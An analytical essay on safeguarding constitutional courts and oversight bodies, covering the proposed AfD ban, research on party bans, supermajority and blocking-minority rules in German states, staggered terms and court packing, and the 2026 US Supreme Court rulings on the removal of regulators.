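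None of the three federal bodies had filed an application by early December, and they were still arguing about whether to examine the case for one. On 4 December the interior ministers of the federal government and the states ended a conference in Hamburg without agreeing on further steps, as Knauth (2026) reported in *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*. Rhineland-Palatinate's premier, Gordon Schnieder, wants a joint working group on the matter, according to *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026), and the state premiers meet on 10 December. Alice Weidel, one of the AfD's leaders, told MOZ in *„Sie werden es probieren“* (2026) that she expected an application in 2027.

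A ban on the AfD has considerable support. In August, at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling for an immediate application, according to n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026). They accuse the party of policies that violate human dignity and democracy. In October, the sociologist Gerald Knaus estimated that supporters were only three votes short of a majority in the Bundesrat, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Tausende bei Demos für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

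Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* collects opponents' reasons against a ban. Merz considers the legal hurdles very high. Markus Söder, the leader of the CDU's Bavarian sister party, fears making the AfD a martyr. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warns that a case could last for years and still fail. In a poll of 1,000 people in May 2026, 47 percent opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

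The second NPD case, which took a little over three years, supports Rhein's warning about time. At that pace, an application in early 2027 would produce a ruling in 2030, after the national election due in 2029. The court could move faster, as it did in 1952, but it would have to weigh far more evidence about a much bigger party. If it refused the ban, the AfD could campaign on the judgment.

The 2017 test is no longer an obstacle, because a party at the top of the polls clearly has some prospect of success. The judges would still have to decide whether its aims are unconstitutional. The domestic intelligence service has classified the party's Saxony-Anhalt branch as extremist since 2023, but that isn't a finding that the national party meets the conditions of Article 21.

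Baden-Württemberg's premier, Cem Özdemir, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, have proposed a narrower case focused on the AfD's branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The law allows the court to ban an independent part of a party. A regional ban would leave fewer voters without their party, and the evidence in those states may be stronger. But these states are AfD strongholds in the east, so the ban would apply where the most people would resent it.

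In Saxony-Anhalt, the intelligence service that monitors extremists is a department of the interior ministry. An AfD interior minister would therefore be in charge of the officials who monitor the AfD, and could sit in the interior ministers' conference by the spring, as *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* points out. When a journalist asked whether the other services could still share information with the state, the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, replied that they already share only what the recipient needs to know. That restriction may prevent leaks, but it won't protect the independence of the state's own service.

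Party bans generally work better against parties in opposition, because a governing party can refuse to apply for a ban on itself and can start replacing the people who might apply for one. Bourne and Rijpkema (2022), in *Militant Democracy, Populism, Illiberalism*, name Turkey's Welfare Party as a prominent exception.

### What a ban does to the party's voters

Findings on the effects of party bans seem to conflict. *Party Bans* (Arenas 2021) finds that a longer ban reduced a party's support. *The After Party* (Kao and Weigand) finds that in mature democracies a ban does not change the vote for the party's wider faction.

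Andreu Arenas studied Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque armed group ETA. Spain's Supreme Court banned it in 2003, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in 2009. The ban kept Batasuna out of local elections in every Basque municipality in 2003 but only in some in 2007. In 2011 the party's movement could compete everywhere again. Arenas compared municipalities with longer and shorter bans and found that support for the party fell further where the ban had lasted longer.

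Arenas could also estimate when the party lost voters, because Batasuna had asked its supporters to spoil their ballots in 2007 and the spoiled ballots gave a rough count of those who stayed loyal. By that count, most of the loss seen later had already happened. Arenas thinks that voters learned about other parties while Batasuna was absent, and that some of them switched. He finds less evidence that having no councillors hurt the party. His conclusion should worry supporters of bans a little, because it implies that governments can use bans to weaken ordinary competitors.

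The comparison is good, but Spain did not choose the municipalities at random in 2007. The courts targeted candidate lists with ties to Batasuna, and places with such lists may have differed from the others in ways that also affected later elections. The ban also did not end the movement. A successor coalition won about a quarter of the Basque vote in the 2011 local elections, after the movement had turned away from violence. In 2024 its successor, EH Bildu, won as many seats in the Basque parliament as the first-place party.

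Andrew Kao and Matthias Weigand, both at Harvard, collected 1,357 party bans in 120 countries since 1900. They use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change after a ban with the change over the same period in places without one. Their outcome is the vote share of the banned party's whole faction, meaning the party and others like it. In simplified form they estimate

faction's vote = β × (votes before the ban × after the ban) + country effect + year effect + error.

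The faction keeps all of its votes if β is zero and loses half of them if β is −0.5. Kao and Weigand find no effect in mature democracies, while autocrats' bans divert about half of the faction's votes.

Kao and Weigand think most bans fail because they are incomplete. The banned party returns under a new name, or its voters find a similar one. Other parties then copy parts of its programme to attract those voters, which Kao and Weigand measure by comparing the wording of manifestos. In the AEA's interview about the research, *How effective are political party bans?* (2026), Kao said that a ban may even make a party's faction more likely to be represented in government. One of their examples is Lower Saxony. After the 1952 ban, a conservative rival, the German Party, gained the premiership there for the only time in its history. Their other example is Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party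 with 24 percent of the regional vote. After a Belgian court found in 2004 that it had broken the anti-racism law, it dissolved itself and came back as Vlaams Belang.

These results can all be true. Arenas compares one party's support across places where the ban lasted for different lengths of time, while Kao and Weigand measure a whole faction's vote across countries. A voter who moves from Batasuna to a peaceful party with similar aims counts as a loss in the first study but might count as no change in the second. The Basque ban was also unusually hard to evade, at least in 2003, and Batasuna's ties to an armed group gave its voters a reason to leave that supporters of most banned parties don't have. The null result doesn't rule out an effect, because governments tend to ban parties that are growing, and a faction whose vote stays flat after a ban might have grown without it.

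Votes are also the wrong measure of whether a ban protects courts and election commissions. A ban could succeed without reducing the faction's vote if the voters move to a party that leaves the judges alone, as arguably happened in Lower Saxony. It could also reduce the vote and still fail if a smaller, angrier successor later joins a government. Schmotz and Gerschewski's *Is Militant Democracy Effective?* examines more useful outcomes, using data on democracies from 1945 to 2024 to test whether bans change public confidence in institutions, the gradual decline of democracy, or the chance that democracy breaks down. The conference abstract describes this design but gives no estimates, though it mentions the view that party bans helped make Turkey more authoritarian.

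### Turkey and Thailand

Turkey imposed 16 of the 52 party bans that Bourne and Casal Bértoa analysed, all 16 after 1983. Its constitution requires parties to respect, among other things, the unity of the state and the secular republic. Prosecutors used the unity requirement against a series of Kurdish parties, and the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly ruled against such bans. The court held that a party may campaign to change even the structure of the state if it uses peaceful and democratic means.

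Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Welfare Party under the secularism rule in January 1998. The Islamist party had won over 21 percent of the vote in the 1995 election and led a coalition government for about a year. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban, reasoning that a state need not wait until a party has begun to carry out a plan incompatible with democracy.

The ban did not keep the movement from power. The court banned a successor party in 2001. Some of its politicians, led by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then founded the Justice and Development Party (AKP), which won nearly two thirds of the seats in 2002 with 34 percent of the vote. In 2008 the chief prosecutor asked the court to ban the AKP. Six of the eleven judges voted in favour, one fewer than the law required, and the court halved the party's state funding instead.

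The AKP now had a good reason to change the court. In 2010 it won a referendum on a package of amendments that enlarged the court from 11 judges to 17 and changed how they were chosen. When an application to ban the main pro-Kurdish party, the HDP, reached the court in 2021, Erdoğan and his allies had chosen most of its judges. The HDP, which had won almost 12 percent of the vote in 2018, ran its candidates under another party's name in 2023 for fear of a ban.

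This history doesn't clearly vindicate or refute Turkey's secularists. They were right that the movement might weaken democratic checks. But by using the courts against it, they showed its leaders what a court can do to a party and gave them a grievance that many voters shared.

Thailand's courts have gone further. A tribunal set up after the 2006 coup dissolved the party of the ousted prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, in 2007, and the Constitutional Court dissolved its successor the following year. In 2020 the court dissolved Future Forward, a young reformist party that had come third in the previous election, over a loan from its leader. Its successor, Move Forward, won the most seats in 2023 after campaigning to soften the law that punishes insults to the monarchy. The court ruled that the campaign was an attempt to overthrow the democratic system in which the king is head of state.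 In August 2024 it dissolved the party and barred its executives from politics for ten years. The remaining members of parliament regrouped in a new party within two days.

The Thai court used the language of militant democracy to ban a party that wanted to reform a law through parliament. The Election Commission had asked for the ban, and the judges had needed the approval of unelected legislators to take office, most recently a senate chosen by the military government. Two bodies that exist to protect elections had therefore removed a party that won an election. A clause against enemies of democracy gave them the power to do this, and voters could do little about it because both bodies were independent of elected politicians.

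Careful drafting can reduce this danger somewhat. According to Baraník, European human rights law requires any ban to have a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim and a pressing social need. He also describes guidance from the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutional matters, that parties should not be held responsible for what members do without authorisation. These rules helped Kurdish politicians win judgments at the European Court of Human Rights, but the judgments came years after the bans and did not stop new ones. No comparable court has jurisdiction over Thailand.

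### Milder tools

A state can also cut a party's public funding. After the 2017 ruling, Germany amended the Basic Law so that the Constitutional Court can exclude a party from state funding and tax benefits if it aims to abolish the democratic order, even if it has no prospect of success. In January 2024 the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. This addresses one side of the timing trap, since the state can act against a party that is too small to ban, and voters can still choose it. The effect on a large party is doubtful, because donors can replace the money and the party can tell its members that the government is defunding the opposition.

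Barring an individual from office affects fewer people than banning a party, and a court can do it for reasons unrelated to ideology. In 2025 a French court barred Marine Le Pen, the far right's leading politician, from standing for office for five years after convicting her of embezzling public funds. Brazil's case is closer to the protection of oversight bodies. In 2023 its electoral court barred former president Jair Bolsonaro until 2030 because he had used his office to spread false claims about the voting system. The court had good grounds, but it was ruling on an attack against its own work.

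A movement can often replace a leader more easily than a party can rebuild itself. Romanian authorities excluded Călin Georgescu from the 2025 presidential election over breaches of electoral law, after a campaign that relied on thousands of fake accounts. George Simion, another far-right candidate, won 40 percent in the first round but lost the second. In Turkey, Erdoğan could not stand in 2002 because he had been convicted for reciting a poem. His party changed the constitution, and he became prime minister in 2003.

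Surveillance is milder still, but parties adapt to it. According to research by Brandmann that Bourne and Rijpkema describe, the AfD responded to the intelligence service by presenting itself as more moderate in public and accusing the service of working for the government. That makes later evidence for a ban harder to find.

Some protections do not require a judge to decide which parties are dangerous. Van der Meer and Rijpkema (also summarised by Bourne and Rijpkema) recommend changing features of electoral systems that turn a minority of votes into a majority of seats. In Turkey's 2002 election, for example, parties needed 10 percent of the national vote to enter parliament. So many fell short that the AKP, with a third of the vote, won almost enough seats to change the constitution alone. A lower threshold would have protected the courts from every party equally.

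## Supermajority requirements and the minorities that can block them

A supermajority requirement means that a decision needs more than a simple majority of votes, often two thirds. Many constitutions rely on a two-thirds requirement to stop a government from interfering with the bodies that check it. In 2002, Turkey's AKP had 363 of 550 seats, four short of that threshold. A supermajority requirement can protect an oversight body at four points.

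The most familiar use of supermajorities is for constitutional amendments. If the constitution fixes a court's size and its judges' terms, a government with an ordinary majority cannot change them. But constitutions leave out most details, so some countries also require a supermajority for certain statutes. Hungary's "cardinal laws", which need two thirds of the members present, cover matters such as the organisation of the courts. Such requirements guard against a government rewriting a body's powers or procedures without amending the constitution. A supermajority for appointments stops the governing party from choosing all the members by itself, and one for removals stops it from dismissing members who obstruct it.

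These protections depend on each other. A two-thirds rule for choosing judges is worth little if half of parliament can repeal the rule.

### Shares of votes and shares of seats

Parliaments count supermajorities in seats, so the electoral system determines how many voters a party needs to reach one. Under proportional representation the relation is roughly

share of seats = v ÷ (1 − w),

where v is the party's share of the vote and w is the share that went to parties too small to win any seats. In Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, the AfD took 43.8 percent of the vote, and about 7 percent went to parties that won nothing. The formula gives the AfD 47 percent of the seats, and it won 39 of 83. Two thirds of the seats would have taken about 62 percent of the vote.

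A two-thirds rule can fail when it is needed if the electoral system gives the largest party a much larger share of seats than of votes, because that party may be able to meet the threshold alone. Britain elects one member per district, and the candidate with the most votes wins. In 2024 Labour won 63 percent of the seats with 34 percent of the vote, 23 seats short of two thirds. Hungary's mixed system gave Fidesz two thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the vote in 2010, and in 2026 it gave a two-thirds majority to the party that defeated Fidesz.

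The same arithmetic decides who can block. A blocking minority is a group just large enough to stop a decision that needs a supermajority, which for a two-thirds rule means anything over a third of the seats. Four recent state elections in eastern Germany, all proportional, gave the AfD these results:

| Election | AfD vote | AfD seats | Seats needed to block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saxony 2024 | 30.6% | 40 of 120 | 41 |
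| Brandenburg 2024 | 29.2% | 30 of 88 | 30 |
| Thuringia 2024 | 32.8% | 32 of 88 | 30 |
| Saxony-Anhalt 2026 | 43.8% | 39 of 83 | 28 |

The party won a larger share of the vote in Saxony than in Brandenburg, but it gained a blocking minority only in Brandenburg and fell one seat short in Saxony. About 14 percent of Brandenburg's voters chose parties that won no seats, roughly twice the share in Saxony, and this increased the seat share of every party that entered parliament.

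### The German court amendment of 2024

The Basic Law of 1949 let the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half of the Federal Constitutional Court's judges, but left nearly everything else about the court to ordinary law, including the number of judges and the length of their terms. In a written statement to the Bundestag, the lawyer Karpenstein noted that jurists had called this dangerous since the 1960s. A government with a bare majority could have created a third panel of judges and filled it.

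In December 2024 parliament moved the main rules on the Constitutional Court into the Basic Law. Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) provides for two panels of eight judges. They serve for twelve years or until they turn 68, cannot be re-elected, and stay in office until a successor arrives. The court had backed the plan, pointing to autocratic movements abroad that had attacked constitutional courts (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024).

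Hamenstädt reports in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that 600 of the Bundestag's 733 members voted for the amendment. At the election two months later, the AfD and the Left together won more than a third of the seats, so the parties behind the amendment could no longer have passed it alone.

To resolve blocked elections, the amendment also lets the Bundestag pass a law allowing one chamber to elect a judge if the other has not done so by a set deadline. The Bundestag passed that law the same day.

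However, the rule that a judge needs two thirds of the votes is still in the ordinary statute on the court, not in the Basic Law, as shown by the companion bill, SPD, CDU/CSU, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen und FDP's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024). A future government could therefore repeal it with a simple majority and choose the Bundestag's half of the judges alone. It would still have to wait for seats to fall vacant, since it could not add new ones or shorten terms. One advantage of leaving the rule in ordinary law is that a simple majority could lower the threshold if a hostile minority ever stopped all elections to the court.

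### The failed election of July 2025

The new rules faced an early test in July 2025, when the Bundestag was due to elect three judges. With all 630 members voting, each candidate needed 420 votes. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had 328, and even with the Greens they would have had only 413. Only the AfD or the Left could have supplied the rest, and the Christian Democrats have a party resolution against working with either.

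The coalition took the election off the agenda at short notice before that problem arose, as DW reported. Many Christian Democrats had refused to vote for Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor whom the Social Democrats had nominated. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, attributes this mainly to her liberal position on abortion, and reports that Chancellor Merz and his parliamentary leader had tried to persuade their members to support her. On 25 September the Bundestag elected three judges by a two-thirds majority, including a different Social Democratic nominee in place of Brosius-Gersdorf, according to The European Conservative's *Bundestag Ends Deadlock With Election of New Constitutional Court Judges*.

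Part of the chancellor's own party was enough to block the nominee, so a blocking minority need not be an opposition party or hostile to the court. The rule arguably did its job by keeping out a nominee whom a large group in parliament considered too partisan, but it also let a faction overturn an agreement between party leaders. The delay did little damage because the judges who were due to leave stayed until their successors took over.

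If the dispute had continued, the Bundesrat could have stepped in. The state governments hold 69 votes there, and electing a judge takes 46, so 24 votes can block one. AfD governments in all five eastern states and Berlin would have 23 votes, one too few. But a coalition government whose partners disagree normally abstains, which has the same effect as voting against, so the AfD could also help block a judge from within a coalition. In a speech to Bremen's constitutional court, the jurist Britz concluded that a federal court that relies on the Bundesrat as a safeguard also relies on sound constitutional government in the states.

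### Thuringia's empty committees

Thuringia's parliament elects the members of the state's constitutional court by a two-thirds majority. In April 2024, Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional lawyers, warned that a party with more than a third of the seats could block these elections. Parliament did not change the rules to prevent this, and in September the AfD won 32 of the 88 seats, more than a third.

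The AfD has since used its blocking minority in a dispute over parliamentary posts. Thuringia's parliament needs a two-thirds majority to fill the committees that help choose judges and public prosecutors. Particle.news' *CDU Pushes New Plan to End AfD Blockade of Thuringia Judicial Committees* reports that the AfD withheld its votes after the other parties rejected its candidates for deputy president of parliament, and that it then demanded the presidency. The CDU had offered it one seat on each committee. ntv's *Bekommt Thüringen bald den ersten AfD-Verfassungsrichter?* (2026) reports that important judicial committees were still unfilled in June 2026 and that two seats on the constitutional court were about to fall vacant.

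The other parties then had to decide what to concede. In July, the Social Democrats' youth wing demanded a debate on whether the party should help elect an AfD nominee to the state's highest court (ntv, *SPD-Dilemma*, 2026). By October the parties had a package deal, but it came into doubt because the AfD had no candidate to put forward (ntv, *Verfassungsrichter gesucht*, 2026). The supermajority rule was meant to keep partisans off the court, but it had brought a party that the state's intelligence service classes as extremist close to a seat on it.

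The two-thirds rule has also worked against the AfD. RTL's *Thüringen* (2026) reported that in the same month the party's motion to dissolve parliament and hold new elections fell well short of the two thirds it needed.

Thuringia may not have to refill its judicial selection committee before it can appoint judges. Verfassungsblog's *In dubio pro Richterernennung* (2025) questions that requirement and finds a legal way around it in the federal law on judges. If this is right, the AfD has less leverage over ordinary judgeships than both sides have assumed.

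### What other states have changed

Saxony-Anhalt reformed its constitution in May 2026, before its election. Under the amended text, Landtag von Sachsen-Anhalt's *Landesverfassung* (2026), parliament elects constitutional judges by two thirds of the members present, who must also be a majority of all members. If parliament has not replaced a judge within six months, the court proposes a candidate, whom parliament can then elect by a majority of all members. Judges whose terms have ended stay on in the meantime.

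In the new parliament, the AfD's 39 members can block any election that requires a two-thirds majority. After six months, though, the court's candidate needs only 42 votes. The other five parties have 44 between them, so they can fill a seat if they vote together.

Other offices in the state have less protection. The data protection commissioner, who monitors how public bodies use personal data, needs the votes of only a majority of all members. In October the new parliament elected an AfD politician as its president, who formally appoints and dismisses the leaders of the state audit office. An ordinary majority can elect a president, but recalling one takes two thirds of all members, or 56 votes. This threshold would protect an honest president from a hostile government, but it also makes it hard for the other parties to remove the current president, regardless of his conduct.

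Mecklenburg-Vorpommern tried something similar and failed. On 1 July 2026 its parliament voted 45 to 26 for a bill to protect the constitutional court from blocking minorities, according to *SPD, Linke und Grüne scheitern mit ihrem Versuch, das Recht zu schützen* (2026), a statement by Humanistische Union, a civil rights group that supported the bill. It needed 53 votes, two thirds of the 79 members. The AfD and the CDU had said beforehand that they would not support it, and the CDU saw no need for it.

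Berlin's justice minister also drafted rules to protect the city's constitutional court. Verfassungsblog's *Vorbild mit Nachbesserungsbedarf* (2026) approves of much of the draft but criticises it for offering no way to fill a seat that a minority is blocking.

### Ways out of a deadlock

The simplest remedy is to let members stay until someone replaces them. This avoids a vacancy when a term ends, but not when a member dies or resigns. Members of the US Federal Election Commission may stay on after their terms end, but the commission still lost its quorum. Staying on can also prolong a deadlock, since a party that likes the current member has no reason to agree on a successor.

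A substitute appointer, such as the other chamber in the German amendment, puts pressure on a body that fails to decide. This works only if different people control the two bodies. In a state with a single chamber, the only obvious substitute may be the court itself, and a court that chose its own members would have a weak claim to democratic authority.

The threshold can also drop after a delay. In October 2026 four Green members of the Bundestag proposed this for lay judges, who sit beside professional judges in criminal trials. According to beck-aktuell's *Mögliche AfD-Regierung* (2026), their paper would keep two thirds as the norm, but after repeated failures to reach it, the state's judicial selection committee would decide or, in states without one, a simple majority. But a government that knows a simple majority will be enough in six months has little reason to compromise now, and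 it may even provoke the deadlock.

Landtag Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Verfassung des Landes Mecklenburg-Vorpommern* (2026) addressed this with a mechanism taken from the proposals for Thuringia. The bill would have lowered the threshold after six months but let parliament choose only among three people nominated by the court. A majority that waited would get an easier vote but lose control over who was nominated. This seems the best of these designs for a court that is still sound. Saxony-Anhalt's version is cruder because the court makes a single proposal, which a hostile majority can keep rejecting.

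Both versions rely on the judges' independence. A captured court would nominate people like its present members, and a later parliament would need a two-thirds majority to elect anyone else. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's bill had no safeguard against this. A possible one would be to have several bodies make nominations, such as the highest courts of neighbouring states, so that an attacker would have to capture more than one.

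### Schwartzberg's objection

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules on principle. In *Counting the Many* (2014) she argues that to count votes is to treat each person's judgement as worth the same, and that only majority rule does this consistently. The arithmetic is simple. If a decision needs a share q of the votes, its supporters need

q ÷ (1 − q)

votes for every vote against. At one half the ratio is 1, at two thirds it is 2, and at three quarters it is 3. Under a two-thirds rule, one opponent of change therefore counts for as much as two supporters. The rule favours the existing state of affairs, however unjust, and the people who do well out of it.

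Defenders of supermajorities usually reply that they protect vulnerable minorities. Schwartzberg answers that they protect any minority large enough to block a vote, and vulnerable groups often aren't. Most ethnic or religious minorities can't win a third of the seats, but a large party or a wealthy region easily can. She would rather slow majorities down than let minorities stop them, for instance by requiring a second vote after an election. Sweden has long amended its constitution this way, with a simple majority in each vote.

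One reply to the charge that supermajority rules treat voters unequally draws on a theorem that the mathematician Kenneth May published in 1952. He showed that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. A two-thirds rule treats the options unequally, because a vote against change counts for more, but it still treats voters alike, because the result stays the same if two of them swap ballots. This answers the charge only in part, because if the same people want change year after year, they always need two votes for every one against.

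A better reply is specific to oversight bodies. Judges and auditors have to check the majority, so if the majority alone appoints them, it chooses who checks it. That is a good reason to require wider agreement for appointments. It is a weaker reason to require it for every change to the laws governing these bodies, since some changes will fix flaws in those laws.

A supermajority requirement for appointments may not preserve the status quo. When no candidate for a court wins enough votes, the deadlock rules determine whether the seat stays empty, the old judge remains or someone else chooses the new one. Drafters therefore decide which outcome the requirement favours when they write those rules.

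El Salvador's old rule that two successive legislatures must approve a constitutional amendment shows a weakness in Schwartzberg's remedy. In April 2024, days before its term ended, the outgoing legislature approved a change to that rule. President Bukele's party had already won the election for the next legislature, so voters never had a chance to judge the proposal.

### Amendment rules and amendment rates

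If supermajorities favour the status quo, constitutions with stricter amendment rules should change less often. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested this in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015). They reviewed scholars' indices of how hard constitutions are to amend and found serious problems with them. They then compared formal rules with what they call amendment culture, a society's shared attitude to whether changing the constitution is desirable. Because attitudes are hard to observe across countries and centuries, they used the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy.

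That rate predicted amendments better than the formal rules did, which had little measurable effect. Germany fits the pattern, since parliament has amended the Basic Law more than sixty times despite the two-thirds rule.

The result has limits. Drafters who expect frequent demands for change may choose strict rules, which would hide the effect of strictness. The old amendment rate may also partly reflect old rules that the new constitution kept. More importantly for oversight bodies, a technical correction and an attack on a court each add one to a count of amendments. A threshold could let through dozens of amendments the parties agree on and still stop the few that one party wants to force on the others.

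Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that raising a threshold from two thirds to three quarters will make the protected body safer. German parties amended the Basic Law often because they were used to reaching agreements. As that habit weakens, the two-thirds rule becomes harder to meet, both for those who want to protect the courts and for those who want to control them.

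## Staggered terms, outside appointers and protection from dismissal

A government that lacks the votes to rewrite an oversight body's rules can still wait for the body's seats to fall vacant and then fill them. Three rules together make that wait long. Members serve long fixed terms, so they need nothing from the current government for years. Their terms are staggered to end on different dates, so no government fills all the seats at once. For-cause removal protection lets a government dismiss a member only for stated faults such as neglect or misconduct, which stops it from creating vacancies itself.

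Each rule depends on the other two. If long terms all end in the same month, whoever governs that month can fill every seat. If a president can dismiss members at will, it hardly matters when their terms end. Protection from dismissal without a fixed term amounts to life tenure. A court's balance then depends on when judges die and on judges retiring when a government they like is in office.

### How long a government has to wait

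Take a body with N seats and terms of T years, with the endings spread evenly. One seat falls vacant every T/N years, so a government in office for t years fills about

N × t ÷ T

seats. When N is odd, a majority is (N + 1)/2 seats. Filling that many takes at most

(N + 1)/2 × T/N = T/2 + T/(2N)

years, so a government gains control soon after half a term has passed. It waits one interval less, T/2 − T/(2N), if the first seat happens to fall vacant on the day it takes office.

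| Body | Seats | Term | A vacancy every | Years to a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A small commission | 5 | 5 years | 1 year | 2 to 3 |
| A court with very long terms | 9 | 18 years | 2 years | 8 to 10 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 1.4 years | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| US Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 years | 6 to 8 |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal | 15 | 9 years | 0.6 years | 4.2 to 4.8 |

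An appointer can gain a majority on the small commission within three years, which is less than a normal parliamentary term. A president who serves eight years cannot gain one on the court in the second row, because he fills only four of its nine seats and the fifth comes up on the day he leaves at the earliest. For nine seats, eighteen years is the shortest term that guarantees this. Adding seats helps little, since gaining a majority takes about as long with fifteen members on five-year terms as with five.

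An honest government that inherits a captured body has to wait just as long.

### Defeating the calculation

The formula assumes that members serve their full terms, but often they don't. If Federal Reserve governors stayed seven years on average instead of fourteen, a seat would open every year, and a president could fill four of the seven in one term. Lisa Cook joined the board in 2022 to serve the last two years of Janet Yellen's term, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). If a successor serves only the rest of the term, later vacancies stay on schedule, but the president still gets an extra appointment.

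Governments can also make officials leave early. In 2012 Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which pushed out about 270 of them. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the change that November, but few of the judges returned to their old posts.

Another method is court packing, or enlarging a court to fill the new seats. A government with k supporters among N judges must add more than N − 2k seats for a majority. With three of nine, it needs four new judges, who give it seven of thirteen. President Carlos Menem of Argentina enlarged his country's Supreme Court from five judges to nine in 1990, and Argentines began to call the result the "automatic majority". Turkey enlarged its constitutional court in the same way in 2010, and Hungary enlarged its own from 11 judges to 15 in 2011.

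In the best-known attempt at court packing, President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 for up to six more Supreme Court justices, one for each sitting justice over 70 who did not retire, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) quotes Rexford Tugwell, who thought Roosevelt's motive may have been a 1935 ruling that limited his power to dismiss a regulator. If so, Roosevelt tried to pack the court because it had upheld a regulator's protection from dismissal. The US Constitution does not fix the number of justices. Fixing the number of seats in the constitution, as Germany did in 2024, prevents packing by ordinary law.

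A government can also gain control without appointing anybody. In March 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, had two Democratic and two Republican members. President Donald Trump dismissed both Democrats, which left the two Republicans in control before the Senate had confirmed his nominee for the fifth seat. The law still bars any party from holding more than three of the five seats, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

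Staggering terms is pointless if officers can be dismissed at will. In a footnote to *Cook*, Chief Justice John Roberts observed that without protection from removal, a term's end date limits how long an officer can serve but doesn't guarantee that the officer will stay until then.

### The end of Humphrey's Executor

For 91 years, the American law on for-cause protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the dismissal of one FTC commissioner. President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Hoover appointee, two years into a seven-year term without stating a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC exercised no part of the executive power and worked as an aid to Congress and the courts, so Congress could protect its members from dismissal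 without cause. Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and had described the president's power to remove executive officers very broadly.

In 2025 President Trump dismissed two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in circumstances much like those of *Humphrey's Executor*. He did not accuse them of any fault, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

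Roberts, writing for the majority, started from the text of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to a single president. A president cannot carry out every law himself, so officers do it for him, and Roberts argued that they answer to him only if he can dismiss them. He cited the First Congress, which assumed that the president already had this power when it worded the 1789 laws creating the first departments. Under some 80 statutes, the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in federal court. Roberts classed all of this as executive power, whatever the judges of 1935 had called it. He also thought little of the precedent was left to overrule, since the Court had acknowledged in 1988 that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive, and had refused in 2020 to extend the protection from dismissal to an agency with a single director.

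Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officers, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built agencies on the 1935 ruling. She argued that the House in 1789 settled whether the president had the power to dismiss officers, but never decided whether Congress could limit it. Roberts answered that these are the same question, because Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution. Historians still argue about what the 1789 vote meant, and I doubt the debate is as strong evidence as either side claims, because the legislators gave several different reasons.

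Sotomayor's practical argument is harder to answer. She said that rules on party balance, long terms and multiple members lose force once a president can dismiss any member, and she cited the FTC, which was down to two commissioners, as proof.

Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about its consequences. Congress had given these agencies broad powers to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought presidents would not control them, and now presidents do. Congress granted these powers by simple majorities, but a president will probably veto any attempt to take them back, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The supermajority requirement therefore now protects the president's control of the regulators.

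### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors while she challenged her dismissal. The board's seven members serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. She denies it. The accusation appeared on social media, and President Trump demanded her resignation there within half an hour. He declared her dismissed five days later.

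The government argued that no court could review the president's judgement of what counts as cause and that, if one could, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity would qualify. Cook argued that only a few specific faults counted, such as poor performance in office, so conduct before her appointment did not. Roberts rejected both positions. He left the exact meaning of "cause" open but set a substantial threshold. Whether a charge meets it depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The question is whether the charge shows that the governor is unfit or the president simply wants someone more congenial. Without such a threshold, Roberts reasoned, a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted.

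The decision rested on procedure. Before the president decides whether to remove an officer with a fixed term and for-cause protection, the officer must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post demanding resignation provides none of these. The Court has not decided whether Cook committed fraud or whether fraud would be sufficient cause to remove her. The president may try again to remove her if he follows the procedure.

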